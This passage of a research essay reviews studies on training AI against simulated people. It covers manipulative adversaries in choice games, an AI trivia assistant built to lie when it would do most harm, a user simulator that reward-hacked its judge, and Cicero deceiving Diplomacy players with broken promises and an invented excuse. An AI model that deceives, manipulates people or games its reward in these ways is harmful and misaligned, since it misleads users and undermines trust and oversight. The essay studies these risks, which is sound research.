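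An assistant based on GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths tasks with a role-played simulator, but 57.4% with the fine-tuned one. *Flipping the Dialogue* treats the lower score as a more realistic estimate. It may be, but the score shows only that the fine-tuned simulator is harder to work with, and a confused simulator would be too. On τ-bench, where it had to play a customer, the same simulator had an index of 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A stronger test is to train assistants against different simulators and then see how well those assistants work with people, as Suh and colleagues do.

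Wang and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, with a judge model providing the reward. Given the person's earlier messages, the judge compares a real reply with a simulated one and rates which is more likely to be real. For comparison, they trained another version to match the content of the real reply. Its content became more accurate, but the judge didn't rate its replies as significantly more likely to be real. Training with the judge's reward improved both content accuracy and the judge's ratings.

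Wang and colleagues found that when the simulator received only a description of the person, it was about as convincing as when it also had the person's past messages, but worse at predicting what the person would say. Negotiation is among the settings they have not tested.

Larger efforts to train simulated users are now under way. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, while Phan and colleagues combine real conversations with an explicit reward for realistic behaviour. The *ODYSSIM* simulator scores 93.2 on the frustration part of the User-Sim Index, close to the 93.5 for people, but its overall index is no higher than DeepSeek-V3.1's. During part of its training, the simulator learned to write into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect, because the judge rewarded this. Between 20% and 25%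 of conversations contained such tricks until the developers added a penalty. A model later trained against such a simulator would be affected by these tricks.

These methods mostly make simulated users' wording more realistic, and make their responses somewhat more realistic. None of them simulates the time after the conversation, when a user could discover a lie.

### A simulated user that fights back

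Zhang and colleagues built *UserLM-R1* to resist manipulation. They first trained it on generated conversations that included the reasoning behind each reply, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for staying in character, reasoning well and countering traps. In the smaller version, the reasoning instructions, the training on conversations and the reinforcement learning each raised the strategy score by three to five points.

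The tactics in the 220 test conversations include hidden charges, invented authorities and optional extras presented as compulsory. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, human experts corrected them, and GPT-4o scored the simulated users' replies.

In one example, a phone repairer quotes 400 yuan for a new screen and describes the adhesive, labour and screen protector as mandatory. Qwen3-32B, the base model for the larger *UserLM-R1*, checks that the items add up to 400 and agrees. *UserLM-R1* asks which items are really necessary. In another example, an agent offers a 999-yuan product for 99 yuan, with two places left and a deadline at midnight. The other four models in the comparison all accept, including DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning describes the sales pitch as far too obvious but concludes that 99 yuan isn't much to lose.

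The results also show that ordinary conversation reveals little about behaviour under manipulation. In ordinary conversations, the larger *UserLM-R1* and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical overall scores, 73.5 and 73.6, and human evaluators slightly preferred DeepSeek-R1. In manipulative conversations, *UserLM-R1* scored 74.5 for strategy against DeepSeek-R1's 57.2, and the evaluators preferred *UserLM-R1* by 168 to 42. A developer who had tested only ordinary conversations would have thought the two models equally good training partners. The strategy score somewhat favours *UserLM-R1*, because it rewards the same counter-questioning that the model's training rewarded.

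Training agents against *UserLM-R1* also had a particularly clear advantage in hiring, with cautious, exacting experts, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the agents' honesty.

### Is the resistance human?

It probably overshoots, although Zhang and colleagues have no human results for the same conversations. DeepSeek-R1's decision to risk 99 yuan on a suspicious bargain counts as a failure, though many people would do the same.

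The choice of personas makes this worse. For each tactic, Zhang and colleagues searched their collection for the 20 personas that best fitted it. The tactic of vague assurances, for instance, targets people who are easily reassured. A faithful simulation of those people would often give in and lose points on the test for doing so.

Real people also seem to resist differently from simulated users. Chen's real non-buyers mostly made an excuse and went quiet. A model that trains against a customer who argues back can practise answering objections but learns little about recognising that someone wants to leave.

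More recent simulated users can be too argumentative even without special training. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found about 1,800 points in real chatbot conversations where the assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user said.

 In each case Huang compared what the real user wrote next with what a simulator wrote from the same conversation. The table gives the share of replies that pushed back when the simulator was GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model:

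| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed with the user, wrongly | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Agreed with the user, wrongly | 12% | 58% |

People object mainly when the assistant disagrees with them, but the simulator objects mainly when it judges the assistant to be wrong. In the last row, it often argues against the opinion it is supposed to hold. Two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back after 43% and 50% of disagreements, about twice as often as real users. A smaller Claude model pushed back less than people. Another language model decided which claims were correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

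A simulated customer that checks facts will probably object to a false claim about how espresso pumps work, which many shoppers would believe. But it cannot check whether the warehouse is full or the discount really ends tonight. Training a sales model with this customer could therefore discourage lies about general facts while still rewarding lies about the shop. Limiting the simulator's knowledge is difficult. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown, the effect of correctness on its pushback fell only from 41 percentage points to 31.

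### What the gap means for the two arguments

Today's simulated users are easier to influence than people. They volunteer information, forgive mistakes and keep considering offers that real customers would ignore. This suggests that some of the tactics a model learns in simulation today will fail with people. Making simulated users more realistic would lead training to favour whatever keeps a reluctant customer from leaving, which could be a better answer or a false deadline.

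Resistant simulators support the honesty argument less than they may seem to, because the 220 test conversations contain only manipulation and don't test responses to good reasons. *UserLM-R1* might resist a repairer who quotes a fair price just as strongly. Adding honest versions of the same 220 offers would show whether its resistance is selective, and testing people on both versions would show how far its resistance exceeds theirs.

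The comparison would have to be large enough to detect small errors, because in the espresso example, errors of three percentage points were enough to determine whether training favoured honesty or lying. Results can also vary between people. In the τ-bench study, the agent's success rates differed by about eight percentage points between two groups of people.

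## Steering human choices after training on a model of human choices

Researchers have already trained programs to influence a model of people and then tested them on new people, though the people pressed buttons rather than conversed. In an early and unusually direct example, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) did this in three simple games. Its live participants faced only programs trained on human-like partners, and it compared more and less human-like partners only in simulation.

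Their method has three steps. They first fit a small neural network to records of people playing the game. After each choice, the network takes in the choice and its outcome, updates an internal memory, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had used the same kind of network in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) to model the choices of people with and without depression.

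The researchers then freeze the network and use reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to influence the network's choices. The network acts as a simulated user that presses buttons instead of writing messages. Some adversaries trained for up to a million iterations, which would have been impractical with people.

Finally, new people play against the adversary. The network still runs, but only to track each person's history. In two of the three games, the adversary uses the network's memory to choose what to do next.

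### The two-button task

The first game comes from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced for researchers who thought they could steer people's choices. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times, pressing one each time. A smiley face means the press earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing.

Before each press, the adversary selects which buttons will give a reward. It can select both, just one, or neither. It scores a point whenever the participant presses the one button that is its target.

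The adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, since otherwise it could reward every press of the target. If a button has five rewards left with five trials to go, the adversary must assign it a reward on all five. Both buttons therefore carry rewards equally often, so an even split of presses is the natural baseline.

Participants see only the outcome of the button they pressed, so the adversary can hide rewards on the other button. Suppose someone presses the target 80 times and the other button 20 times. The adversary could place all 25 of the other button's rewards on trials where this person pressed the target. If the person also collects all 25 of the target's rewards, the target seems to give a reward 31% of the time and the other button never. Every face was accurate, but the adversary chose which evidence the person saw, so this is manipulation in the sense used here.

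Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to the choices of 484 people. The adversary drew 76.4% of the network's choices to the target, and 70% of the choices of 157 new people. Measured from the 50% baseline, transfer is

$$T = \frac{70 - 50}{76.4 - 50} \approx 0.76$$

so about three quarters of the effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the rest may have been lost partly because the people who supplied the data differed from those who met the adversary.

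### How the adversary timed the rewards

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the network was likely to keep pressing the target, the adversary used up the other button's rewards on trials when the network was unlikely to press it and see them. It also began rewarding only some of the target presses, which barely changed the network's choices and saved rewards for later. If the network tried the other button, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to draw the network back.

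The adversary also adapted to individual habits. One simulated participant tended to try the non-target button once, get nothing, and return to the target on the next press. The adversary therefore placed a reward on the non-target button right after each of these visits, when the participant was likely to be back on the target.

These tactics depend on predicting a particular person's next press. A schedule fixed in advance cannot do this because it does not adjust to what the person has just done.

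### Swapping the adversaries

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on a simpler partner, an artificial agent that uses Q-learning. This is a standard learning rule, and psychologists often use it as a model of human choice. The agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each button is worth. After pressing a button and receiving reward $r$, it updates that button's estimate:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

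The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The agent usually presses the button with the higher estimate.

The adversary used a different strategy against this agent. In the first half of the game, it assigned a few rewards to the target and none to the other button, which was enough to keep the chance of a target press at around 70 to 80%. It left most of the other button's rewards until late in the game, when it also rewarded the target more often to offset them.

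The researchers then tried each adversary on the partner that the other had trained with. The table shows how often each partner chose the target:

| Adversary trained on | Network fitted to Q-learning agents | Network fitted to people | Live people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agents | 73.8% | 58.1% | Not tested |
| People's choices | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

The transfer argument predicts this pattern. The adversary that trained with the cruder partner was much less effective on a more human-like one. Its advantage over an even split fell from 23.8 percentage points to 8.1.

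However, according to the supplement to Dezfouli and colleagues, both swapped tests used fitted networks. The human-trained adversary had an advantage on the human-fitted network because it had trained with that exact network and could exploit its quirks. A fair comparison would test both adversaries on live people, but nobody has tested the Q-learning adversary that way. If it also kept 76% of its effect when moved from the network to people, it would draw about 56% of their choices, compared with the 70% that the human-trained adversary achieved.

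Dan and Loewenstein had found a similar pattern in an earlier simulation that steered a Q-learning agent towards a target button. A fixed reward schedule designed for that agent drew 64% of its choices to the target, and one that adapted to its choices drew 70%. Schedules designed for CATIE, a different model of human choice, drew only 53% and 52%, slightly less than the 55% drawn by a simple rule that put the target's rewards first and the other button's last.

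### Steering people without a model of them

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the method that biased people most in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. The method was based on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns and dislike seeing them break, rather than on a model fitted to anyone's choices.

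Their program rewards every second press of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, before the gaps shorten again. Pressing the other button interrupts the pattern. The program places the other button's rewards on trials where the target also has one, or leaves them until the end. On average, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time, nearly the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved. The experiments were separate, but both used participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the same game and payments.

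The bias came at a small cost. People who divided their presses fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the others collected 24.6.

This limits the transfer argument. Training against a human-like model is one way to find tactics that work on people, but an old idea from psychology may work just as well. A language model is pretrained on a lot of text about selling, so it might already have learned about false deadlines and try them early in training against a simulated customer, and even a crude one might reward them.

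### Mistakes on demand

The second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants see 350 shapes in a row and must press the space bar for "go" shapes, which make up 90% of the total, but not for "no-go" shapes. The adversary can choose only the order of the shapes, not how many of each there are, and in this game it receives no information about the participant's responses.

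Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then tested an adversary trained against this network on 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The adversary moved more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but still spread them out because a cluster would have made people more cautious.

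An increase of 2.2 errors is modest, but the adversary achieved it without access to any responses, so the fitted network must have captured some weakness that many people share. The adversary only arranged the shapes so that attention failed more often, which is not persuasion in any ordinary sense because it changed nobody's mind.

### One model of people, two goals

The third game is closer to a commercial relationship. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters triple this amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

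Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to 232 investors whose trustee repaid random amounts. The investors tended to invest more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries against this network, rewarding one for its total earnings and the other for minimizing the final gap between its earnings and the investor's.

Both adversaries worked on new people. The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than the fair adversary or random repayments did. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the selfish adversary or random repayments did. Each adversary did only slightly worse with people than with the network.

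The selfish adversary repaid generously at first to gain trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little early on, the adversary might return as much as 75% to encourage larger investments. The fair adversary also began with high repayments to build trust, but later kept them in proportion to what the investor had sent. For example, when an investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled amount, leaving each side with roughly 20 units.

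The two adversaries used the same knowledge of people to pursue whichever goal the researchers rewarded. They also used it to make the same opening move, so an observer who saw only the first few rounds might have struggled to tell them apart.

The honesty argument partly holds in this game. The simulated investor reacted to bad treatment, which gave even the selfish adversary a reason to repay. But that incentive weakens as the game nears its end. Suppose the investor sends all 20 units in round nine, so the trustee holds 60 and would normally return half. By keeping everything, the trustee gains 30 units. If it plans to return nothing in round ten anyway, it loses three units for each unit the investor cuts from the final investment. Keeping everything in round nine therefore earns more unless the investor cuts the final investment by more than 10 units, and in round ten it always earns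 more because no investment follows.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the same three steps for a benign purpose. In the game, a planner repeatedly divides money from a shared fund among four players, who each choose how much to put back. What they return grows by 40%, but players who keep everything can drain the fund. The Google DeepMind team trained networks to imitate human players, trained a planner to maximise the simulated players' total gains, and then tested it with 40 new groups of people. An earlier project, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used the method to design a way of sharing money that players would vote for.

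The planner produced about 150% more for the players than the best of three simple rules, and shared the money more equally. It often cut off players who didn't contribute, but soon let them back in.

Koster and colleagues credit this success to how closely the virtual players resembled real ones. Outcomes with virtual and real players matched closely, but the team did not test whether a planner trained against less accurate virtual players would do worse. They also built a simple rule that imitated the planner's policy, and it worked equally well, so once training has found an effective tactic, others can copy it without a model of people.

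### Does a better model do more harm?

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this on live people. Teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players discussed their answers and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team then scored the points it had given to those who were right.

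The assistant was 75% accurate for the first ten rounds. For the remaining 15, it tried to harm the team. When it lied, it backed a wrong answer from the player who had been most accurate so far. It had to limit how often it lied, because a team that stopped trusting it would give it no points.

To decide when to lie, the assistant used one of two models of how people allocate trust. One was a formula from psychology that counts the assistant's past successes and failures. The other was a neural network fitted to players' behaviour, which predicted much more accurately how they shared out influence. The formula predicted this less accurately than assuming that everyone received equal influence.

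The assistant that used the network lowered scores more than the one that used the formula, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The drop for the network assistant's 13 teams was also significant on its own, while the drop for the 12 teams facing the formula could have been chance.

This is some of the best evidence for the transfer argument outside conversation, since the influence was plainly deceptive and the targets were real people. But the comparison between the two assistants isn't clean, because they differed in several ways that could each have affected how much harm they did. The network-based assistant's objective was to minimise the team's score. The other's was to lower the score relative to a team without an assistant, and it also had a penalty tied to its ratio of right and wrong answers. The network-based assistant planned five rounds ahead, while the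 other planned the whole game.

The players noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes added up, but by then they had already lost points. Deception was relatively easy to detect in this game because the correct answer was revealed after every round.

A model of people can also be quite inaccurate and still be useful for manipulation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. In one task, participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each recommendation came with an explanation of how much factors such as education and age had contributed to it.

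Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of between 42 and 80 people per task. It predicted new decisions with only 65 to 79% accuracy. They then searched directly, case by case and without reinforcement learning, for altered explanations that would push the network's prediction towards a decision they had chosen. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it.

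When Li and Yin chose target decisions that were unfair to a particular group, such as women in the income task, the altered explanations made real people's decisions significantly less fair. The explanations improved people's decisions in most tasks when the targets were chosen to help. In both cases, people generally didn't notice anything odd about the explanations. Even the helpful explanations misrepresented why the AI had made its recommendation.

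### What the games leave out

These experiments make steering easy to measure by removing most of what happens in a conversation. In the two-button task, the adversary has four options per trial. A sales model can write any message, so it has far more chances to find an exploit in the simulator. The 76% transfer in the button task may therefore be higher than a conversational model would achieve. But a conversation also offers many more tactics that could work on people.

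Participants also had little reason to be suspicious. They had no seller to question or claims to check, and with a cent at stake per press, it was hardly worth asking whether someone had rigged the buttons. A customer spending £300 has more reason to be careful and can also walk away.

Another difficulty is that the networks learned from people in ordinary conditions, but the adversaries created unusual ones. The $2e$ bound holds only if the model is accurate for every tactic, including tactics that nobody in the data had faced. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce this problem. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the results to the data, and training again. Koster and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their planner on data from all their earlier experiments. If a developer of a manipulative system did this, each round would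 make the next one more effective.

### Larger models of human choice

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2020 experiments, but much larger models of human choice now exist. The best known is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. According to *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), its training data contain over 10 million choices from more than 160 psychology experiments, and it often predicts people better than models that specialists designed for a single task.

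Nobody appears to have trained a program to steer people with Centaur as its training partner and then tested the program on people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give a reason to expect problems with Centaur in this role, even though it might look ideal. They distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from that person's real history and playing the whole game alone. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice can do fairly well at the first task, but it will press the same button indefinitely when it plays alone.

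Centaur has a milder form of this problem. In one game, the first button paid 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the rates swapped after 50 presses. Centaur predicted choices better than ordinary Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning algorithm, so the result doesn't directly compare Centaur with people. In a second game, which did use human data, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one, but Centaur playing alone did not.

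A training partner has to generate choices on its own, because no human has yet faced the tactics the adversary is trying out. An adversary trained with Centaur might learn that a few early rewards are enough to keep someone on the same button for the rest of the game. This would only exploit the simulator, because real people would soon try the other button.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows how large the difference between predicting and responding can be. Xie created artificial players with known decision rules, then trained several networks to predict their choices among four options. In the version where rewards mattered most, a fine-tuned Llama model had an average prediction error of 0.392, close to the true rule's 0.356 and far below the 1.386 expected from guessing.

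Xie then replaced each player's past rewards with another player's while leaving the past choices unchanged. If a model depends on rewards as strongly as the real player does, its predictions should now be much worse. The true rule's error rose by 2.07, but the Llama model's rose by only 0.19. A recurrent network of the same general type as the one Dezfouli and colleagues used depended somewhat more on rewards, and its error rose by 0.46. One likely reason is that players' past choices reveal a lot about their past rewards, so a network can predict well while relying little on the rewards.

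A simulated customer could have the same weakness. It might predict most of what real customers write next because interested people tend to stay interested and bored people tend to stay bored. That would be little evidence that it predicts how they react when the seller invents a deadline. To test this, a developer would have to make the same change to the sales pitch for real and simulated customers, and compare how much each group's decisions change.

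## Diplomacy agents trained with models of human players

In 2022 Meta applied a similar method to the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who holds 18 wins outright. A unit can't dislodge another without support, so players usually need another player's army or fleet to help them attack. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone reveals their orders at once. Promises aren't binding, so England can promise to support Germany's move into Sweden and attack Germany instead, and Germany will find out too late to respond. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centres. The average score is therefore one seventh, or about 14%.

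### What an agent learns from playing itself

Programs for chess and Go became stronger than any person by playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this works because a good enough strategy is safe against any opponent, whatever their habits. A self-taught program can even abandon human customs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the opening patterns that people play in the corners of a Go board, then dropped some of them for its own, which human players now study.

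Diplomacy is different because players need allies, and allies have to understand each other. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that there may be countless workable conventions for cooperating, and that people use only a few of them. For example, copies of one agent might come to treat a certain fleet movement as an offer of alliance, while a person would see it as an attack. Language is the extreme case, since agents that invented their own would almost certainly not arrive at English.

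An earlier agent called DORA learned the game through self-play, without any human data. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy and did very well in the full game with copies of itself, but it played poorly with human-like agents. Relying on a convention that only the training partner shares is much like exploiting a flaw in a simulator, because neither is likely to work outside training.

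### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues' solution was to penalise an agent for straying from human behaviour. They first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate the moves in records of human games. Their planning method then assumes that each player $i$ looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, given everyone else's policies $\pi_{-i}$. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to measure the distance from human play. The divergence is zero if the policy matches the imitation exactly, and it grows as the policy favours moves that people rarely make. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this distance matters.

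If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy chooses each move $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the move's expected score. Suppose people in some position attack 10% of the time and otherwise hold, and that attacking would raise the expected score by 0.05:

| Weight on human play ($\lambda$) | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10%, the same as people |
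| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% |

A large weight therefore gives an imitation of people, blunders included, and a small one gives a player that does whatever scores best.

Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built, trains in games where each player's weight on imitating people varies at random, so its partners range from close imitations of people to players that mostly try to win. Outside training, it assumes the same mixture of opponents but chooses its own moves with a low weight. This resembles the situation in the transfer argument, in which a program pursues its own score using a good model of how people respond.

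### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents against people in a version of Diplomacy without messages. The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, 50 for each agent. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human or agent, who played at least five games, and the ± figures are standard errors.

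| Agent | Partners in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like players who also try to win | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but some with almost no pull towards human play | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Close imitations of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

This is unusually direct evidence for the first half of the transfer argument. Agents trained with human-like partners did well against people, while DORA scored slightly below an even share. The 14-percentage-point gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three times its standard error.

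DORA also differed from the two Diplodocus agents in other ways: it had never seen a human game and used a different planning method. But human data at the start of training is probably not enough to explain the gap. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that first learned to imitate people, then played against copies of itself with no penalty for departing from human play. Against a mixed group of other programs, it scored 15%, close to DORA's 13% and far below the Diplodocus agents' 28% and 29%.

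BRBot's training partners were in one sense the most human, because they simply copied people. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that such copies make bad mistakes more often than people do, and that an agent can overfit to them. BRBot could learn to wait for blunders that real opponents don't make. Diplodocus trained with partners that had some incentive to avoid blunders, which may have made them more realistic opponents. However, the difference between 23% and 27% is well within the margin of error.

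The skill that carried over to people here was choosing moves. An agent can betray an ally without words, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't measure how often theirs did. They did ask three expert players to judge the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent.

### Cicero

Later in 2022, many of the same researchers added conversation in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues). Their agent, Cicero, played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more.

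The website warned users in general terms about AI research, but Meta didn't tell opponents in advance that they were playing an AI in these games. None of the opponents' messages during play suggested that they had realised this.

Cicero combines a planner like the one in Diplodocus with a language model trained to imitate almost 13 million messages from human games. To control what the model wrote, the developers paired each message with an "intent", a set of moves for the sender and recipient that fits what the message says.

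They estimated these intents with another model, which they trained on a "truthful" subset of the games. To select this subset, they calculated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest likelihood.

During a game, Cicero produces a message in four steps:

1. The planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's own move.
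2. It then chooses a move to suggest to the recipient. From the moves that the recipient might plausibly make, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes messages that fit both moves.
4. Several filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict Cicero's planned move or would be bad strategy.

Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it ties its messages to that plan. Before any filtering, expert players judged 93% of these messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% from a version that knew the state of the board but had no intents.

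One of Cicero's filters comes close to choosing messages for their effect on a simulated person. According to the paper's supplement, by Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), Cicero writes eight candidate messages and predicts how the recipient would move after reading each. If the choice of message makes enough difference to Cicero's expected score, it discards the worst three and sends one of the others at random. The filter was mainly meant to stop Cicero from giving away its attacks.

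But Brown and colleagues left conversation out of Cicero's reinforcement learning, so training never rewarded a message for helping to win a supply centre. In the espresso example, Cicero would be like a salesman who copies how other salesmen talk while a separate program decides which machine to recommend.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, said publicly that Cicero would never intentionally backstab.

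Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagreed after reading the published transcripts. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, a definition that doesn't require an AI system to have intentions. In their strongest example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the same area. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

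In another case, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Whether the North Sea case was a lie depends partly on how long an intention has to last. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each message could have matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, because the plan could change after every message. The post considers this defence absurd, since England lost out either way. But it also criticises Park and colleagues for requiring an honest player to keep every promise. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and the decent thing is then to warn the other person, which Cicero didn't do.

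A few selected transcripts can show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games, in which humans filled 69 player slots and Cicero filled the rest. The human players knew they would face an AI. They recorded their planned moves before each negotiation and marked which messages, including their own, they thought were lies.

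Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but not by being unusually deceitful or persuasive:

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

An attempt succeeded if the recipient made the suggested move after originally planning something else. A player broke a commitment by agreeing to a move and then not making it.

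The first row needs caution because a program detected the broken commitments, and only about half of those it flagged were real. The program also missed general promises of alliance, so it would overlook some of the most important betrayals. The low rate is therefore compatible with Park and colleagues' examples. Cicero did deceive people, though apparently less often than they deceived one another.

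The players' suspicions are weak evidence of lying, because the players were very bad at spotting lies. They correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages they received from other people. They may have distrusted Cicero because they could tell it was an AI, and they got better at telling as each game went on. That might also explain some of Cicero's trouble persuading them.

Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, gave a simpler explanation in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He said Cicero was good because it knew which moves to make, and it struggled "to be really convincing or duplicitous".

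An experiment without human players supports him. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most effective form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may matter more with human allies, but Diplodocus had scored about as well against people without messages as Cicero did with them, though in a different competition.

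### Where the deception came from

According to the transfer argument, training with human-like partners will reward whichever lies work on people. Cicero's training never rewarded lies in conversation, so this can't be the whole explanation for its deceptions, and the system's design suggests other causes.

The girlfriend excuse probably came from imitating people, who write such things in online games. Intents didn't prevent it because they control only what a message says about moves. The developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to prevent such inventions, but they couldn't anticipate all of them.

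Broken promises could arise because the planner gave little weight to what Cicero had already said. It chose the final move $a$ that maximised

$$u(a) + 0.003 \ln \tau(a)$$

where $\tau(a)$ is now the probability that a person would make this move after the same conversation. Suppose people who had agreed to a truce were ten times less likely to attack than to keep it. The attack would then lose only $0.003 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.007, relative to keeping the truce. An average player scores 0.143, so betrayal was worthwhile if it gained more than about a twentieth of an average score. A larger weight would have made Cicero keep its word more often, roughly as often as people do, but possibly at a cost to its results.

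Cicero's promises about later turns constrained its play even less. Its planner chose only the current move, and a model that imitated people supplied the future moves that its messages were based on. Cicero could therefore promise an ally what a typical player would promise for next year without having planned to do it.

The consequences of lying were also mostly missing. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't consider how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of a game. It estimated future scores from simulated games without conversation. From these it could learn that players tend to retaliate right after an attack, but not that they remember broken promises. The league was anonymous, so players couldn't distrust Cicero for lying in an earlier game, which removed one of the conditions under which repeated play rewards honesty.

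The human players' behaviour fits the honesty argument better. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only 45 of their messages to each other. They sent Cicero more messages, but their rate of lying per message was still two to three times higher with Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, they lied more to a partner that didn't impose realistic consequences, as a trained model would if the honesty argument is right.

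*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still classifies Cicero as deceptive, because it judges a system by what it leads people to believe, not by what its developers wanted. It attributes the deception to a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans and to filters that help conceal them. That seems right about the concealment, but other parts of the design, such as the intents and the truthful training data, encouraged honesty. An agent with equally realistic models of people could have been much more deceptive, or less, depending on these design choices.

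### Negotiators since Cicero

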